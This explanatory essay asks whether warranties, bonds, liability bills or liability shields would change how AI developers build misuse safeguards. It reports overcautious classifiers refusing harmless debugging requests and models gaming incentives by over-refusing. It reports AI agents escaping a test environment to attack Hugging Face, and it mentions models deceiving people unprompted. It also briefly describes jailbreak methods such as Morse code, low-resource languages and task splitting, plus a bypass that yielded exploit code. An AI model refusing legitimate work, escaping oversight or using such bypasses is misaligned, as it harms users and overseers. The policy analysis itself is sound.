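# Would warranting AI safeguards against failure change how they are built?

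## What it would mean to warrant an AI safeguard

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI model from giving harmful help, such as a recipe for a nerve agent or working code for an attack on a power grid. Developers of the most capable models add safeguards because knowledge that helps a chemist or a security engineer can help a poisoner or a thief just as much. Safeguards sometimes fail, and one way to make developers pay when they do is a warranty, a seller's promise that a product will perform as stated, with a remedy if it does not. Whether a warranty would change how developers build safeguards depends a good deal on how it defines failure, which it could do in more than one way.

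### The layers around a commercial model

Developers start building safeguards during training. They can filter dangerous material out of the text a model learns from, though filtering that much text is expensive and error-prone. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests, mostly by having people rate its answers and adjusting it towards the ones they rate highly. Some also use adversarial training, in which they collect prompts that have got around the model's safeguards and train it to handle them properly. All of these methods help, but none is reliable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks.

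Other safeguards operate while people use the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), an industry document, calls them "detection and intervention". *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible set for a hypothetical developer. Users have to prove their identity to open an account. A safety classifier, a separate AI system that looks for danger, checks each request and rejects the harmful ones, and a second classifier checks the model's answer before the user sees it. The developer suspends and then bans people who keep making harmful requests, and may report the worst of them to the authorities. It also pays outsiders who report ways to get past the safeguards, buys such methods on black markets when they are cheap enough for an amateur to afford, and retrains the model and the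 classifiers on them every 24 hours.

Access control is a further layer. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic calls combining imperfect layers "defense in depth" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, and their misses were unrelated, one request in a thousand would get past all three. In practice, a phrasing that hides a request's purpose from one layer may well hide it from the next, so the true rate is probably higher.

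Safeguards also make a model less useful. Anthropic sets its classifiers to reject some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. As a result, programmers run into refusals during routine debugging. If a payment scheme charges a developer for the harmful requests it lets through but not for the harmless ones it refuses, the developer can pay less by refusing more of both.

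### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. People have used simple ones, such as writing a request in Morse code, translating it into Swahili or another language that is scarce in the training data, or splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions asked in separate conversations. Many current models resist most of these tricks, but attackers keep finding others. One crowdsourcing exercise described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

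Jailbreaks vary widely in what they unlock. Anthropic separates minor jailbreaks, which only get answers to requests that the classifiers block out of caution, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, each a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful answers. Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones in its models, and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully immune.

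A warranty against all jailbreaks would therefore be a promise to pay more or less continuously. A developer could more sensibly promise that jailbreaking will be difficult, since testers can measure difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has found vulnerabilities in every system it examined, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by more than a factor of a hundred, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below about $14,000 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable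 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### From bypass to harm

Between a weak safeguard and an injured person there is a chain of four events:

1. Someone testing the model finds a bypass.
2. Someone using the model in earnest gets a harmful answer.
3. The answer makes that person more able to cause harm than the other tools within reach would have done. This gain is called misuse uplift.
4. The person acts, and harm follows.

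A developer could promise to pay when a tester demonstrates a universal jailbreak, when its logs contain a harmful answer to a real user, when experts agree that an answer gave real uplift, or when a victim proves a loss.

Clymer and colleagues put the whole chain into one formula, which is useful here because it separates what testers can measure from what experts have to guess. In slightly simplified notation, the yearly risk is

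R = a × D × (the average of p(T))

where a is the number of serious attempts at some large-scale harm in a year, D is the expected damage if an attempt succeeds, T is the time an attacker is willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Uplift is R with the safeguarded model minus R with no model at all. Safeguards enter the formula as delay. If an attacker needs r answers and could get Q of them a day from an unguarded model, the work takes r/Q days. With safeguards it takes r/Q + E(r), where E(r) is the time that goes into getting round them. Suppose the unguarded work takes 30 days and jailbreaking adds 60. An attacker must then persist for 90 days to reach the chance of success that 30 days would have bought, and many will give up first.

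A developer can measure E(r) by paying a red team to try to break the safeguards and timing how long it takes. Estimates of p, a and D come from capability tests and expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues describe their own model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. So if a payment were tied to a later step in the chain, the parties would have to argue more about numbers that nobody can observe.

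The problem with paying early is that most early failures lead to no harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, illustrates this with an imaginary scientific process in which every step must succeed. Each step works 95% of the time with the full detail an unguarded model would give, and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on the best red teamer's results against the safeguards, the paper assumes a 60% chance of full detail and a 40% chance of half, so each step works 77% of the time. The safeguards therefore lower the chance of finishing a one-step process from 95% to 77%, and a 50-step process from about 8% to about two in a million. An attacker who could repeat failed steps would do much better, and the model is only illustrative. Still, it gives a reason to think that a contract paying for every harmful answer would pay for many that did not help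 anyone cause harm.

A dispute from June 2026 shows how much the choice of event can matter. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Nobody disputes that this was a bypass. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. A warranty against any bypass would have paid out, but one against universal jailbreaks would not have, and on Anthropic's account neither would one that required uplift. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of uplift, so under a real contract someone else would need to decide whether there was any. Scales for grading the severity of jailbreaks are one attempt to give such a judge criteria.

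Clymer and colleagues simulated what happens after a universal jailbreak appears. With their example parameters, three months passed before the risk crossed the developer's limit, which left time for a repair within one month. A contract could likewise charge the developer only for bypasses it leaves open past a deadline. This would suit harms that take an attacker months of work but would be useless against harms that take a few days.

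Harm matters most, but it is the hardest event to attribute to a safeguard. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, and the victim never learns that AI played a part. The link to AI can be disputed even when the harm is certain. A widow whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

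### Who promises, who collects, and when

A warranty is only one of several arrangements that could make a safeguard failure expensive, and people often run them together.

| Arrangement | Who takes on the duty | Who collects | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The seller | The buyer | When the product does not perform as stated |
| Indemnity | One party to a contract, often the seller | The other party | When that party suffers a covered loss or faces a covered legal claim |
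| Insurance | An insurer, in return for a premium | The policyholder, or people with claims against it | After a covered loss |
| Bond | The developer, which sets money aside or buys a guarantee in advance | Whoever the bond names | When the event named in the bond occurs |
| Tort liability | Nobody promises; the law imposes the duty | The injured person, who may be a stranger | After a settlement or a judgment |

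Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-313*, a seller's factual statement or promise about goods is a warranty if it becomes "part of the basis of the bargain", even if the seller never uses the word "warranty". A model that customers reach over the internet may not count as goods, so a developer and its customer would do better to write the promise into their contract. The larger limitation is that a warranty protects the buyer, and the victim of a failure may not be the buyer. For example, a criminal could use a jailbroken model to shut down the computers of a hospital that never bought anything from the developer. An indemnity can also cover a customer against claims that outsiders bring, but it still protects the customer first. A bond can name anyone as its beneficiary, including a public fund, and the money remains available even if the developer later goes bankrupt.

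Unlike the rest, insurance moves the loss away from the developer. That can weaken the developer's incentive to take care, a problem known as moral hazard, unless the insurer charges more to developers with poor safeguards. To do that, the insurer must be able to identify those developers.

Tort liability, the body of law under which injured people sue for compensation, needs no contract. Its usual standard is negligence. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law excerpted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, defines a negligent person as one who "does not exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances". The main factors are how likely harm was, how severe it might foreseeably have been, and how burdensome it would have been to prevent. Judge Learned Hand turned these into an inequality: a defendant is at fault for skipping a precaution if B < P × L, where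 B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of injury and L the size of the loss. Suppose a $2 million filter would remove a 1% chance of a $500 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million, so a developer that went without the filter would be negligent. The formula has critics, including Weil in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*. Under the negligence standard, a developer that has taken every precaution worth its cost owes nothing for the harm that happens anyway, whereas under strict liability it would owe for that harm too.

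A warranty resembles strict liability in that the buyer has to show that the safeguard failed, but not that anyone was careless, which is hard for a court to decide. It may also remove a bad incentive that van der Merwe and colleagues identify in negligence law, under which a company may avoid investigating or recording its models' risks in case the record later helps a plaintiff. They add that courts disagree about when a company is liable for a criminal's misuse of its product, as the varied treatment of gun manufacturers shows, and that no form of liability can recover more than the company owns. A warranty would have a similar limit, because it could cover a catastrophe only up to the amount that the developer, its insurer or its bond can pay.

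### Why the evidence is indirect

It would be hard to test whether warranties improve safeguards by comparing developers that have to pay for specified failures with similar developers that do not. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so the sample would be very small, and the worst harms are rare enough that years without one would be weak evidence. Court rulings don't add much, since there was little if any case law on the liability of companies that develop general-purpose models when van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024.

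Outsiders would also struggle to see whether safeguards had improved. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that many details of developers' safeguards are confidential, often for good reason, and that an accurate assessment can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. It is also not well established how much existing safeguards achieve in ordinary use, as opposed to in tests. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in its summary of the 2026 safety report that tracing a harm to a particular design choice is difficult because responsibility is spread over so many companies and people.

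The remaining evidence bears on parts of the question. Economic models predict how much a company will spend on preventing accidents when it has to pay for them. Adversarial tests can show whether a contract could define a bypass precisely enough for an arbitrator to recognise one, and trials and simulations of misuse can show the same for uplift. Insurers' policies and exclusions indicate which of these risks anyone will take on for a price, and existing technology contracts show what sellers already promise and how they limit those promises. Statistical studies of other industries measure what happened to safety when the rules about paying for accidents changed. The closest available evidence to a direct observation is the conduct of AI developers in the few cases where a safeguard failure has already caused them a loss.

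## Proposals for making developers pay when safeguards fail

Lawyers, campaigners and economists have proposed several ways to make AI developers pay for harm that their models help to cause. Others want to protect developers from some of those claims. Few proposals on either side would make anyone pay simply because a safeguard failed. In most of them, payment depends on an injury, and the state of the safeguard matters, if at all, as evidence about who should bear the loss.

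### Wider liability

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, published two model bills for American state legislatures in July 2026. If passed, either bill would bind the companies that train or control the most capable general-purpose AI models.

Alex Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would have courts treat a model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. Anyone injured by a defective model could then sue for whatever damages the state's product liability law allows, however small the loss. To decide whether the model was defective, a court would consider whether its guardrails, refusals and output filters were "reasonably robust against foreseeable circumvention, jailbreaking, prompt injection" and the removal of safety training. (Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material the model will read.) The court would also consider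 how the developer controlled access and monitored use, and whether the people who tested the safeguards had enough independence, expertise and time to find weak points.

The developer would have to keep its test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If it could not produce them, the court could assume they would have counted against the developer. This would reduce the temptation, under negligence law, to avoid writing risks down.

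The bill lacks a standard that engineers could build to. Suppose a red team needed $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak. A plaintiff could call that cheap, and a developer could call it the best in the industry. Both might be right, because under the bill neither matching the state of the art nor complying with regulations clears a developer by itself. The developer would learn whether its safeguards were robust enough only when a court ruled on a particular injury. Congress has its own product liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, it would let people sue developers and deployers under federal law.

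The institute's strict liability bill, *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would declare developing and releasing these models an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. Developers would have to pay for any catastrophe a model caused, whether or not the model was defective or they were careless. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims could sue for their losses with no upper limit, and a state attorney general could seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, or more where infrastructure was involved.

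A developer with excellent classifiers would therefore owe as much after a catastrophe as a developer with none. It would benefit from building them because they make a catastrophe less likely. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that victims cannot prove a defect when a few companies control the evidence. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and the bill has no rule for cases where a criminal used a model's help. The institute gives assistance with a bioweapon as an example, so it evidently means to cover misuse, but a developer's lawyers would argue that the criminal caused the harm.

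Two other provisions of the bill could affect developers' choices. Developers that release a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Since a developer cannot repair a copy that someone has already downloaded, this would mainly affect whether developers release the weights at all. The bill would also void any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a developer for liability under the act. The institute wants to stop developers from shifting responsibility to smaller customers. Read literally, though, the clause would also void liability insurance, because an insurer is not a frontier developer. The product liability bill avoids this problem by limiting the ban to companies in the model's supply chain.

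Courts might not need a new statute to impose strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that they can and should apply the existing doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities to advanced AI. He gives the example of a developer that does all the standard training and testing before releasing a model, which someone then jailbreaks and uses to run a massive internet scam. Under negligence law, the developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the guardrails were unlikely to hold, because courts ask whether it took the usual precautions and seldom whether it should have released the model. Under strict liability, it would have to pay the scam's victims, which would give it a reason to delay the release until better safeguards existed.

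Some catastrophes would cost more than any company or insurer could pay, so Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. If a model caused a modest harm that showed it could easily have caused a disaster, the developer would pay for both the harm and the risk it had run. Suppose near misses happen k times as often as the disaster, and a developer can pay at most M for each. For the developer to face the full expected cost of a disaster of size H, each near miss must cost it H/k, so H can be at most k × M. If M is $10 billion and there are 1,000 near misses per disaster, the damages could account for a disaster of up to $10 trillion. With 10 near misses per disaster, the limit is $100 billion.

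The scheme requires courts to estimate the size of a harm that did not happen, and Weil says researchers still need to develop methods for this. Courts would also have to decide what counts as a near miss. Weil's main example is a model that deceives people without being told to. A small fraud committed with a universal jailbreak might also qualify if the same jailbreak would have unlocked help with a pathogen, but a developer could reply that someone who commits fraud would not necessarily commit terrorism.

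### Bonds

Investors, rather than the developer, can put up the money for a bond. The money stays in a protected account, and the developer pays the investors interest for bearing the risk. If a specified event occurs before the bond expires, the money goes to victims; otherwise, the investors get it back. Insurers already use catastrophe bonds of this kind for hurricanes and earthquakes.

One design lets each developer choose its own trigger, provided it defines the trigger before selling the bond. The reasoning is that nobody can list in advance every way an AI system might go wrong, and a list in a statute would soon be out of date. Independent auditors would rate the developer's risk management, and investors would demand higher interest if they distrusted its practices or definitions. The design is mainly meant for unintended model behavior, such as exploiting a loophole in instructions,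 but a developer could also name a universal jailbreak as the trigger.

A developer selling a bond that pays out when its safeguards fail would have little reason to write a broad trigger for the payout. Investors lose their money when the trigger is met, so they charge less for a trigger that is hard to meet. Suppose an investor could earn 4% a year safely and would lose everything if the bond paid out. The investor breaks even at an interest rate of (1 + r)/(1 − p) − 1, where r is the safe rate and p is the chance of a payout. That rate is about 6.1% if p is 2%, and about 9.5% if p is 5%. A developer could lower its rate from 9.5% to 6.1% by strengthening its safeguards, but it could do the same much more cheaply by writing a narrower trigger. The auditors would have to notice which it had done, and somebody would have to look after the interests of the victims, who are not party to the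 sale.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) has a more detailed plan for catastrophe bonds, which developers could issue voluntarily or regulators could require as a condition of a licence. It offers three kinds of trigger. A court award would be accurate but slow. A measurable technical event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would be fast, but it is hard to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. An industry-wide total of AI-related losses would avoid arguments about which company was to blame, but would make careful developers share the cost of careless ones. The suggested compromise is to freeze the money when a specified technical failure occurs and release it once a court confirms liability.

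Each developer's interest rate would include a surcharge that rose or fell with an independent index of its safety practices. This surcharge is the part of the plan that could change how safeguards are built, but its effect would be small at the fund size AI Frontiers expects. AI Frontiers estimates that developers would pay 10% to 14% a year, and that five of them paying about $10 million each would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. If the five shared $500 million equally, each percentage point on the rate would cost a developer $1 million a year, whereas AI Frontiers puts developers' spending on safety research and compliance at hundreds of millions a year. The entire fund would also be smaller than the $1 billion of property damage at which the institute's strict liability bill begins to apply, although AI Frontiers thinks the market could grow to several billion dollars within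 years.

### Shields against liability

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) thinks that lawsuits are a poor way to govern what users do with AI. Nobody can sue a telephone company because a swindler made calls over its network. Ball puts AI in the same class of technologies, with so many uses that making the provider pay for every misuse would amount to making it pay for society's problems. Liability usually depends on whether a harm was foreseeable, and almost any harm is foreseeable from a machine that can reason. Ball also expects plaintiffs to pursue the richest company involved, even if another party is more at fault, and expects judges and juries with no expertise to set the first safety standards. About half of the money awarded in tort cases never reaches the victims.

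The comparison with telephones is weaker where a developer can recognise and block a dangerous request. Weil similarly argues that nobody knows how to build a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers are working on safeguards that separate good uses from bad ones. The strength of the analogy depends on how well those safeguards work, so it may hold for open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards, but fail for models that a developer runs on its own computers.

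Ball instead proposes a voluntary scheme in which a government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit participating developers once a year. In return, certified developers would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing their models. A victim could still sue the person who misused the model. A developer would lose its immunity if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its certifier found that it was not meeting the standards. If the commission revoked a certifier's licence for being too lax, every developer it had certified would lose protection at once. This rule is meant to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier.

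A safeguard failure would not itself trigger a payment under this plan, but it could still be expensive if the developer lost its certificate and, with it, its immunity from claims. Ball says governance should encourage resistance to jailbreaks, among other things, and leaves the details to the certifiers. They could set more exact requirements than any statute, such as a minimum cost for finding a universal jailbreak that rises every year. However, an annual audit is slow for safeguards that developers may change within days. Ball also mentions weaker versions of the immunity. For example, it might apply only to incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage. Above that amount, the developer would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, but a plaintiff could rebut that presumption.

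Later the same year, Ball drafted a federal bill with a different emphasis. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) aimed to "clarify and reinforce the common law as a means of AI governance" and would establish a three-year "national learning period" to prevent a patchwork of precautionary state rules.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), SB 3444, would protect developers from some liability without involving a certifier. As Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February, the bill would exempt a developer from liability for a "critical harm" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer must have published a safety protocol, followed it until the model's release, and published a report on the model's risks. A critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people,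 or at least $1 billion of property damage, which a model "caused or materially enabled". It must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or criminal conduct by the model itself without meaningful human intervention. The bill would therefore not protect a developer whose jailbroken model helped a hacker black out a city, because the hacker was human and used no such weapon.

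The thresholds resemble those in the institute's strict liability bill, but the consequences are almost the reverse. The Illinois bill requires the protocol to describe the developer's safeguards and how the developer judges whether they work, but it sets no minimum for how well they must work. A developer that published a weak protocol and followed it would keep its protection unless a court found this reckless. The protection also doesn't depend on following the protocol after release, when people find most jailbreaks. A developer that has written a similar protocol can also qualify for the protection by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements for AI models, or by signing an agreement that lets a US federal agency test its models.

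OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a blueprint that OpenAI published in June for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law. This could undo the liability protection OpenAI had backed, because SB 3444 would stop applying once federal law imposed overlapping requirements.

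Anthropic took a position between the two camps in a 2024 letter about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. In the passages that Weil quotes, Anthropic opposed detailed safety rules and preferred to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes. It wrote that a developer should share liability if its safety protocol fell short of the field's best practices or standards and this materially contributed to the catastrophe, even if someone else also helped cause it. This would tie payment to the quality of the safeguards more closely than strict liability does. Weil objects that the best practices of an immature field may not be good enough, and that a developer that knows this should still have to pay. By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted a different form of outside pressure in an agreement with the White House.

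### The turn to existing law

In autumn 2026, the US administration came to favour liability over new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability laws would work better. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". It did not specify what would happen to a company that failed to do so, or who would collect. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak, and that few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be.

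OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines they agreed on in December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditors might still be useful to a payment scheme, because a warranty or bond needs someone other than the developer to establish that a safeguard failed.

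In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General sued OpenAI in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

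The complaint in this case alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments. The failures at issue are therefore in containment and monitoring, and no user jailbroke a model. A warranty on a commercial model's safeguards would not have applied. The immunity Ball proposes would not have helped OpenAI either, because it covers only misuse by others, and Ball cites a model escaping from testing as an example of what a developer should answer for.

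One part of the complaint resembles a warranty claim. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. The state is in effect trying to hold the company to a promise about its safeguards that was not in any customer's contract. Florida made similar claims, among others, when it sued OpenAI in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*, the ten claims in that suit include four of deceptive or unfair practices, two of product liability and two of negligence.

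According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. The complaint mentions more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. At one violation per occasion, the penalties would total about $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if each customer who relied on a misleading statement counted as a violation. The court orders may matter more to OpenAI's engineers than the penalties, because a judge could require specific safeguards.

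### How each proposal would treat a jailbreak

An example with three possible outcomes makes the proposals easier to compare. Suppose someone finds a universal jailbreak for a commercial model. In the first case, a tester reports it and nobody is harmed. In the second, a criminal uses it to steal $20 million from a retailer. In the third, a terrorist uses it to make a chemical weapon that kills 100 people.

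| Proposal | Tester reports it | $20 million theft | 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's product liability bill | No payment | Developer pays if the court finds the model defective | Same |
| Institute's strict liability bill | No payment | Bill does not apply | Developer pays if the model caused the deaths |
| Weil's strict liability | No payment | Developer pays, perhaps with punitive damages | Developer pays, perhaps with punitive damages |
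| Bond with issuer's own trigger | Depends on the trigger | Depends on the trigger | Depends on the trigger |
| Catastrophe bond | At most, money frozen | Probably too small | Bond pays if the trigger is met |
| Ball's shield, certified developer | No payment, but certificate at risk | No payment unless grossly negligent or worse | Same, unless lawmakers cap the shield |
| Illinois SB 3444 | No payment | Bill does not apply | No payment if the developer met the conditions and was not reckless |

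The drafters have defined harm much more precisely than safeguards. The strict liability bill and SB 3444 both measure harm in casualties and dollars, and a court could apply those numbers without technical knowledge of safeguards such as classifiers. Only the institute's product liability bill mentions jailbreaking in its text, and only as one consideration among many.

The near-empty first column matters most for safeguard engineering, because a bypass that a tester can demonstrate is the failure that engineers can measure and fix before anyone is harmed. Bonds and private certification could both put a price on such a bypass, but nobody has yet written the clause that would do so. It would have to specify the model version, who may test it, how much time and money they may use, and which harmful answers count.

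## What economic models predict

Suppose the missing clause were written and required a developer to pay a fixed sum whenever its safeguards failed in a specified way. Economists have modelled warranties like this since the 1970s, mostly for cars, appliances and machinery. Their models omit much that matters for AI, but they help distinguish contracts that would change how safeguards are built from contracts that would only transfer money.

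### How much effort a payment buys

Let e be the amount a developer spends on safeguards, p(e) the chance that they fail during the contract, and W the payment for a failure. A developer that cares only about money will choose e to minimise

e + p(e) × W

so it keeps spending for as long as another dollar of effort saves more than a dollar in expected payments. To get numbers out of this, suppose that p = 0.2 × exp(−e), with e in millions of dollars. The safeguards then have a 20% chance of failing if the developer spends nothing, and each further million cuts the chance by about 63%. Setting the derivative to zero gives e = ln(0.2 × W), with W also in millions, as long as W is more than $5 million. At or below $5 million, the best choice is to spend nothing.

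| Payment per failure | Effort | Chance of failure | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | None | 20% | $1 million |
| $50 million | $2.3 million | 2% | $1 million |
| $1 billion | $5.3 million | 0.1% | $1 million |

A $5 million warranty doesn't change the safeguards here because even the first dollar of effort saves only a dollar in expected payments. The warranty works only as insurance, giving the customer some compensation if the safeguards fail. Above $5 million, each tenfold increase in the warranty amount, W, adds $2.3 million of effort and makes failure ten times less likely.

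These figures are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on how effective effort is. If it took $10 million to achieve what $1 million achieves in the example, a $50 million payment would prompt no effort. A $1 billion payment would prompt $30 million of effort and still leave a 1% chance of failure.

Even without a warranty, a developer whose safeguard fails may lose customers or attract regulators. If the resulting losses come to R, the developer bases its safeguard spending on R + W. With R at $50 million, it would spend $2.3 million on safeguards without a warranty, and a $5 million warranty would raise that by less than $100,000. So a small warranty might change nothing, either because the developer has too little at stake to make any effort worthwhile or because it already has much more at stake than the warranty adds.

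*Warranties* (Wehrt 1998), a survey of this literature, describes a model in which nobody can enforce sellers' promises, but buyers abandon sellers that disappoint them. Reputation alone then leads sellers to choose close to the best level of quality, provided that buyers learn of defects quickly. Buyers hear about a public jailbreak quickly, but they may never learn that a safeguard failed to stop a fraudster. A warranty would therefore add most to the developer's incentives where failures are hard to see, which is also where a claim would be hardest to prove.

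W is an incentive only if the developer would have to pay it. A developer with $50 million in assets can lose at most $50 million, whether a court orders it to pay that much or $1 billion, so it spends $2.3 million on safeguards in both cases. If a failure would do $1 billion of harm, the expected harm is $20 million, compared with $1 million if the developer could pay in full. The largest developers could pay $1 billion, but they couldn't cover the damages from a much worse disaster. In this model, a company worth $50 billion that could cause $1 trillion of harm would run twenty times the risk it would run if it had to pay for all of that harm.

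Requiring a developer to set money aside would stop it from paying that money to shareholders before a warranty claim, but the developer still could not lose more than it owns. An insurer with more money could restore the developer's incentive by charging a premium of p(e) × W, if the insurer could tell how p changed with the developer's effort.

### Refusing more requests

So far the developer can make failure less likely only by spending money on engineering. It could also set its classifiers to refuse more. Suppose a classifier estimates that a request has a chance q of leading to a payment. Allowing the request costs the developer q × W on average, where W is now the payment for a single harmful answer. Refusing it costs (1 − q) × B, where B is what the developer loses by refusing a harmless request and annoying a customer. Refusing is cheaper when

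q > B / (W + B)

If B is ten cents and W is $100, the developer should refuse any request with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a payment. If W is $10,000, the threshold falls to about 1 in 100,000, and the developer would rather refuse almost 100,000 harmless requests than answer one harmful one. The number of extra refusals depends on how often the classifier confuses the two kinds of request. If it confuses them often, the developer might stop answering questions on whole subjects.

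The option of refusing everything also limits what a developer will pay for a better classifier. Suppose its users ask ten million harmless questions about virology a year. Refusing them all costs the developer $1 million, so even a perfect virology classifier is worth at most $1 million a year to it, however large W is, and raising the payment beyond some point leads to no further engineering.

A wrongful refusal may lose the developer about ten cents, but a virologist who can't get an answer may lose a day's work. A contract could correct for this by also charging for wrongful refusals, though the difficulty would be counting them. If the charge raised B to $10 while W stayed at $10,000, the threshold would return to about 1 in 1,000, and a perfect virology classifier would be worth up to $100 million a year.

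### Effort follows what the contract measures

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed the general form of this problem in 1991. When a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measured tasks can draw effort away from the others. The employer may then do better by paying a flat salary. The usual example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who neglects whatever the test leaves out.

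For an AI developer, the measured task might be resisting jailbreaks in a standard test, and the unmeasured one might be catching a patient criminal who spreads a project over many accounts. Suppose both kinds of failure follow the earlier formula, and either would cost the developer $100 million in lost business. The developer would spend about $3 million on preventing each, leaving each with about a 1% chance of happening. If a warranty adds $900 million to the cost of a jailbreak, and the developer can hire as many engineers as it likes, it spends $5.3 million on preventing jailbreaks and still spends $3 million on catching patient criminals, so safety improves.

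If engineers are scarce and total spending stays at $6 million, the developer instead moves about $1.15 million from the unmeasured task to the measured one. The chance of a jailbreak falls to 0.3%, but the chance of missing the patient criminal rises to 3.1%, so the chance of at least one failure rises from about 2% to about 3.5%. Engineers who can build these safeguards are probably scarce in the short run, so a new warranty with a narrow test could easily do some harm before it does any good.

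Bakshi, Kim and Savva (2015), in *Signaling New Product Reliability with After-Sales Service Contracts*, found a related distortion in a model based on aircraft engines. The seller of a new engine knows whether it is reliable, but the buyer knows only the odds. The seller cannot change how often engines break down, but can keep spare engines so that planes spend less time on the ground. Under one type of contract, the buyer pays a fee and perhaps a share of the repair costs. If this contract includes a full warranty, the seller bears all the repair costs. Under the other type, the seller pays a penalty for the time that engines are out of service.

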